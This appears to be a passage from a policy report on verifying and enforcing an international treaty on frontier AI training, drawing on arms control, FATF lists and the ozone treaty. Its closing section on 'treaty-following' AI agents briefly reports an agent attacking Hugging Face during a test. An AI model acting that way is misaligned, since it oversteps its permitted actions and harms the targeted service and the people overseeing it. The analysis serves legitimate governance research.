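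Chip tracking is far from perfect. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reporters also found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services, which did not require the hardware to cross a border. Dodge and Hochberg cite both cases as proof that a treaty could not be enforced. However, export controls face the same difficulty, and under a treaty inspectors could also visit the buyers.

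Supervisors of frontier AI would have far fewer sites to watch than the labour inspectors in the invented country, who have 5,000 workshops. Few companies train the most capable models, and they need large data centres to do it. A country with five such data centres could station an inspector at each. The comparison with missile bases and declared chemical plants therefore holds for finding the buildings and counting the chips inside them.

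Like the fermenters in the Soviet case, the chips in a data centre can be used for both permitted and forbidden work, so it is hard to verify what they are doing. Large data centres are easier to supervise because of their size, but this advantage may not last. If developers learn to train dangerous models on a few hundred chips, or to spread a training run over many small sites, supervision will resemble the search for small laboratories that made biological weapons so difficult to control. The draft's restrictions on research into more efficient and distributed training are meant to prevent this, but governments would find them the hardest duties to enforce.

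AI developers are also politically powerful because there are few of them. The owners of 3,000 small workshops might obtain an exemption by threatening to vote against the minister, but an AI company can offer investment, tax revenue and an advantage over a rival country. Frudd reports that Trump was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". The draft treaty would be very unlikely to meet that condition because it bans the training runs that the companies' next products depend on.

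## Verification and penalties that narrow the gap

A government can leave a treaty unapplied for years if outsiders cannot see what it does in practice, or if it loses little when they find out. Negotiators have tried to change both conditions in fields such as arms control, banking and ozone protection. Researchers now propose adapting those methods to AI, and some suggest building respect for treaties into AI agents.

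### Checks that do not rely on national reports

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begins with the location of AI chips. Under its simplest plan, inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre, leave cameras behind and keep a register of owners. This needs no new technology, so it could start as soon as governments let the inspectors in. New chips are the easiest to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Millions of older chips are already in use, and nobody has tracked them centrally.

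Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. If 500 of a data centre's 10,000 declared chips were missing, a random check of 60 would find at least one missing about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But sampling can't detect a data centre that the government never declared, which was also the weakness of nuclear inspections in Iraq before 1991. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably find secret data centres, so they would track chips from the factory onwards.

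A chip's location does not show what it is being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to find out, developed from earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and had not gone through formal peer review.

| Method | How it would work | How ready it is | Main weakness |
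|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but not ones that could withstand a determined state | Each side must trust the manufacturer, and old chips may need replacing |
| Devices on the network | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs research | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
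| Sensors, such as power meters | Analysts estimate how much computing took place, and re-run some of the declared work to check it | Needs research | Both sides need a secure place to do the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready now | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Needs little preparation | Some people lie well |
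| National intelligence | Each government gathers its own evidence | In use already | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

One reason to use several verification methods at once is that together they are more likely to expose a violation. If each method has a 30% chance of exposing it, two independent methods have a 51% chance and six have an 88% chance. In the earlier cost-benefit model, 51% was just enough to make real implementation worthwhile. However, methods that depend on staff are not fully independent, because a government that frightens people out of reporting a violation can also frighten them before an interview.

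Baker and colleagues add that a system of checks is only as good as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the route with the lowest risk of being caught. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of violations in declared data centres but only 20% in hidden ones. A government that knew this would use a hidden data centre and face a 20% risk, which better equipment in the declared centres would not raise.

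The methods also apply only to very large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as those using thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100 chips running at 40% of full speed for three months would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 15 times the training limit in the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Methods that can detect a project of that size might miss one just above the draft's limit. A treaty with a higher limit would be easier to verify, but it would permit more of the training that the drafters fear.

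A simpler physical restriction might avoid some of the technical problems. Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data constantly, while answering users' questions requires much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The data centre could then serve customers but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building, but not to the developer's code.

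In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that chips that could securely report their own location were at least two years away. They thought a separate security device, fitted beside existing chips, might take one or two years to develop and another to produce and install. Both estimates assumed that somebody would do the work, so the devices may not exist even after that time has passed. Baker and colleagues also expected that the technical methods could still be circumvented until research made substantial progress. An agreement signed in the near future would therefore have to rely mostly on inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

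Companies and governments will resist any check that might expose their models or data to a rival. Much of the unfinished research aims to let an inspector confirm that a developer obeyed a rule without learning anything else. Baker and colleagues point out that even if this research succeeds, someone still has to establish that the rule reduces the danger. For example, a regulator could verify that every training run stayed below a limit that was set too high to make anyone safer.

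### What older inspection systems suggest

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to evaluate nuclear programmes, and discusses three in detail. Krawec rates a public database of company announcements, research papers and shipping records as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gives voluntary reports by developers a medium feasibility rating. She gives compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre a low rating, because no international body has the power to demand them.

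Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, rate a chip register as highly feasible within a year. The two ratings are compatible because Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want an agreement, whereas Krawec considers what could begin under present conditions. The tools that need nobody's consent provide the weakest evidence. A database may record that a company has announced a data centre, but not what the company runs in it. Voluntary reports have the same defect as the health ministries' self-assessments.

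*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a paper from a two-day event in April 2026, applies data on arms inspections to AI. The data, from Uppsala University, cover 99 ways of checking compliance in treaties made between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the states carried out 95% of the checks. Thirty American inspectors, for example, lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. In treaties with more members, an international body carried out 47% of the checks. Hundreds of states cannot easily inspect one another, and a violator finds it harder to dismiss a neutral inspector's findings as political.

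A deal between the United States and China could therefore follow the missile-factory model, while a wider treaty would probably need its own inspectorate. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the same data. It recommends starting with oversight of AI laboratories under bilateral agreements while states prepare an international body. It found that international bodies were responsible for nine of the 13 arrangements for checking a suspected violation. The sample is small and counts what treaties provide for, not what inspectors did.

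States are often reluctant to request such inspections, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say states tend not to do so when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose making some inspections automatic. An AI inspectorate would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and an unusual pattern would trigger a visit without any government having to accuse another. The main difficulty would be false alarms, because a data centre may use more electricity for many innocent reasons. If inspectors made too many unnecessary visits, members might start to ignore them.

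In *Trust but Quantify* (2026), Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 arms agreements from 0 to 100. The first START treaty on nuclear weapons scored 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but Wan and colleagues attribute the largest differences to politics. Washington and Moscow had equal reason to demand strict checks, and each could insist on them. The 2015 agreement with Iran, which scored 49, does not fit this explanation well, because only Iran had to admit inspectors. The scores also depend on weights the researchers chose. Still, they suggest that a treaty on frontier AI would not get strict verification merely because the technology was dangerous.

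### Public lists and the response of banks

Inspectors can expose a violation but usually cannot punish it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) leaves much of the punishment for weak money-laundering controls to banks. It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have promised to correct serious weaknesses and a "black list" of those that have not cooperated. The grey list imposes no restrictions, but a foreign bank may respond to it by examining payments more closely, charging more or closing accounts.

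Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that international banks moved money away from countries on FATF's lists, and that the lists significantly increased the number of states that criminalized terrorist financing. This is good evidence that the lists affect legislation. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, mentions another reason governments might adopt such rules, which is to protect themselves from the financial harm of money laundering. That motive may well have contributed, but it does not explain why a new law would follow a listing.

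Studies disagree about how much a listing costs. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) cites one study of 38 tax havens that found little effect and another that found a 7–10% fall in the number of payments that listed countries received. The paper itself estimates, for the Inter-American Development Bank, that grey-listing reduces inflows of money by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly economic output, or $650 million to $1.3 billion for a country that produces $50 billion in a quarter. A government may pass a law simply because it expects to lose money if it is listed, even if the loss would have been small.

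It is much less clear that practice also changed. Lagarda and Verastegui did not test whether money laundering fell, and they cite other researchers who argue that listing can trap poorer countries in cycles of superficial compliance. The ratings described earlier are consistent with this argument, with far more passes for law than for effectiveness, but they cannot settle the matter because practice might have been even worse without the lists.

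FATF's lists also have two faults that a similar scheme for AI would probably share. First, only 40–70% of the lost inflows return after FATF removes a country from the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships. The penalty therefore partly continues after a government reforms. Second, a country may fail for reasons that a penalty cannot correct. Federici's *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations* uses Argentina, Brazil and Mexico to argue that evaluators give too little weight to domestic constraints and so expect too much.

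### The ozone treaty's trade rules and fund

The Montreal Protocol put pressure on countries that stayed out. *Article 4*, as reproduced by the UN Environment Programme, required each member to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force. Members also had to ban some products that contained the chemicals. Under later paragraphs of the article, a country that joins but refuses the controls on a newly added chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical.

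According to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the negotiations on plastic pollution, these rules were meant to give countries a reason to join and to stop non-members from profiting while others paid to protect the ozone layer. A refrigerator maker, for example, could not escape the controls by moving to a non-member country and exporting from there. In a study of the rules, Brack concludes that they contributed significantly to attracting signatories and limiting damage to the ozone layer.

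It is hard to know how much of this success to credit to the trade rules, which made it expensive to stay out of the treaty, because members also helped developing countries carry it out after joining. In 1990 they created a fund, paid for by richer countries, that covers the agreed extra cost of giving up the chemicals. If a factory has to spend $1 million on new equipment that will later save it $200,000 in materials, the extra cost is $800,000. Developing countries also had more time to comply.

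However, the trade restrictions depended on membership, and a country could join without controlling its factories. China was a member when illegal CFC-11 emissions came from its eastern region. Air monitoring exposed the emissions and would have worked equally well without any trade rules.

An AI agreement could copy both parts of this design. Members would sell advanced chips only to one another, as the draft treaty proposes, and richer members would pay for regulators and inspections in poorer ones. The comparison is weaker on substitutes. Manufacturers could replace the ozone-depleting chemicals with others that did much the same job, so most of them lost little, but a developer that gives up training a more powerful model may have nothing comparable to sell.

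### Certifying a country's AI rules

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining inspection of national rules with trade penalties. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards, assess how each country regulates AI, and certify countries that met the standards. It would leave the supervision of individual companies to national authorities. Certified countries could refuse to import goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. A country might have to do both to keep its certificate.

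*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary from the British research centre GovAI, names the UN's civil aviation agency and FATF among its models. FATF's record is a reason for some caution, because countries pass far more of its tests of law than of its tests of practice. An AI organisation that certified countries mainly on their statutes would therefore certify many that did not enforce them. To avoid this, it would need to visit regulators, examine the cases they had handled and withdraw certificates when enforcement lapsed.

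Import bans would also be hard to enforce. An engineer may design a car part with the help of an AI model from an uncertified country, and a customs officer cannot detect this by inspecting the part. Importers would have to rely on suppliers' declarations, which brings back the problem of unchecked reports. Controls on chips are more practical because chips are physical goods made in a small number of factories. Since the proposal covers only civilian AI, a government could keep its certificate while its armed forces built systems that no civilian company was allowed to build.

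The proposal could put real pressure on a small country that needs foreign chips and customers, but the United States and China are different. If the United States joined with Europe and Japan, China would risk losing both export markets and chips. But the United States already restricts chip exports to China, so threatening to withhold them would add little. Offering to relax the restrictions in return for certification might achieve more, if China trusted the offer to last.

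If the United States stayed out, the other members would have to ban American goods and services made with AI. Many of their own companies depend on American models, so the ban would hurt them immediately, and Washington could retaliate. Members would have some power over chips, because a few countries in Asia and Europe make the most advanced ones and the machines that produce them. But those countries depend on the United States for defence and would probably not use that power against it.

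Climate policy experts have long asked whether trade rules could bring the United States into a treaty. Shepherd, a lawyer at an American environmental group, drew on the ozone treaty and two others to suggest how restrictions on non-members might broaden American participation. The ozone treaty is a poor test because the United States helped to negotiate it and had few objections. At most, certification could reliably make smaller countries comply with the standards after the United States and China had agreed to them, but it could not make either of those two agree.

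### Conditions on joining

A treaty can require countries to do more than ratify it before they receive its benefits. Negotiators could, for example, postpone the chip sales in the draft AI treaty until a country had passed the necessary law, named a regulator and given it a budget. The European Union's experience suggests that this would produce laws quickly. Central European countries hurried to write EU directives into national law before they joined, but Falkner found that many of the labour laws they passed had little effect in practice.

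Giving a country the benefits of joining in instalments would keep up the pressure on it to comply, but would not help much if inspections were poor. Suppose a country wants 12,000 chips. If it can buy them all as soon as it passes the law, it keeps them even if it never enforces the law. Suppose instead that it can buy 3,000 a year for four years, each time after an inspection, and that one failed inspection ends the sales. If each inspection has a 20% chance of exposing a country that does not enforce the law, that country would still get about 7,100 chips on average. With a 60% chance, it would get about 1,950.

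Treaty bodies can also publish a model law for parliaments to adopt. This helps small countries that have few specialist lawyers, and it makes omissions easier to find, since anyone can compare a national law with the model line by line. But a model law may not fit a country's constitution. For example, the American rule on search warrants for chemical inspections would have been necessary even with a model law. Copying a model is also the easiest way to appear compliant, so a matching text is weak evidence of compliance by itself.

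Regulators need money to hire people who understand what they are inspecting. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Twenty specialists at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, which is a lot for one regulator but less than the price of 1,000 H100 chips. A common fund could pay the specialists' salaries in poorer countries, which would also make it harder for a finance minister to weaken the regulator by cutting its budget.

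Rules on AI will also need revision more often than most. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every six to 24 months, whereas the procedures for chemical weapons inspections have changed little since 1997. A treaty could schedule an annual review of its limits, but this would also give opponents a regular opportunity to weaken them, as the EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI systems shows. Negotiators could reduce this risk by keeping the old limits in force until members agreed on new ones, but a single large country might then be able to block stricter limits.

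### AI agents that refuse to breach a treaty

All these measures act on governments from outside. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes instead to restrict the AI agents that governments use. An agent is a system that carries out tasks with little step-by-step instruction. A treaty-following agent would obey its user's orders unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If an official told it to prepare a training run above the agreed limit, for example, it would compare the order with the treaty and refuse.

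The paper presents this as a way for states to make credible promises. Verifying an arms agreement often requires revealing military secrets. A government that could prove its agents would refuse to break the treaty might not have to reveal every order it gave them. If states came to rely on agents for much of their work, the same method could apply to export controls, the laws of war or human rights treaties.

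No treaty has worked this way, and the nearest examples are commercial. Companies already train models to follow written principles, and one firm has advertised a military model as trained on material that includes the laws of war, though the advertisement does not show that the model would refuse an unlawful order. Scher and Thiergart think that developers could probably make current systems refuse to violate international agreements after a few years of research, but that doing so may be extremely difficult with more capable ones. Developers cannot yet reliably keep their agents within simpler limits. In July 2026, for example, an agent attacked Hugging Face during a test.

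An agent would also have to interpret the treaty. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missile systems, for example, did not specify how far from the border a radar could be and still count as on the "periphery". Two countries could train agents on the same treaty and get different answers to the same question. The paper discusses special rules of interpretation and a tribunal to settle such disputes, but these would help only if states accepted the tribunal's rulings and updated their agents to match.

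The most serious objection to treaty-following agents is that governments must still choose to install them. A government that intends to break a treaty can give the forbidden work to an ordinary agent or to people. Other countries would therefore need to check which agents it uses and confirm that it is not running others on hidden chips. This is the same verification problem as before, and treaty-following agents do not help solve it.

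Treaty-following agents might be more useful to a government that wants to comply but cannot control its own officials. A minister could require every ministry and province to use them, so that a local official who wanted to help a favoured company hide a training run would at least have to do it without the agents' assistance. The next minister could just as easily remove the requirement.
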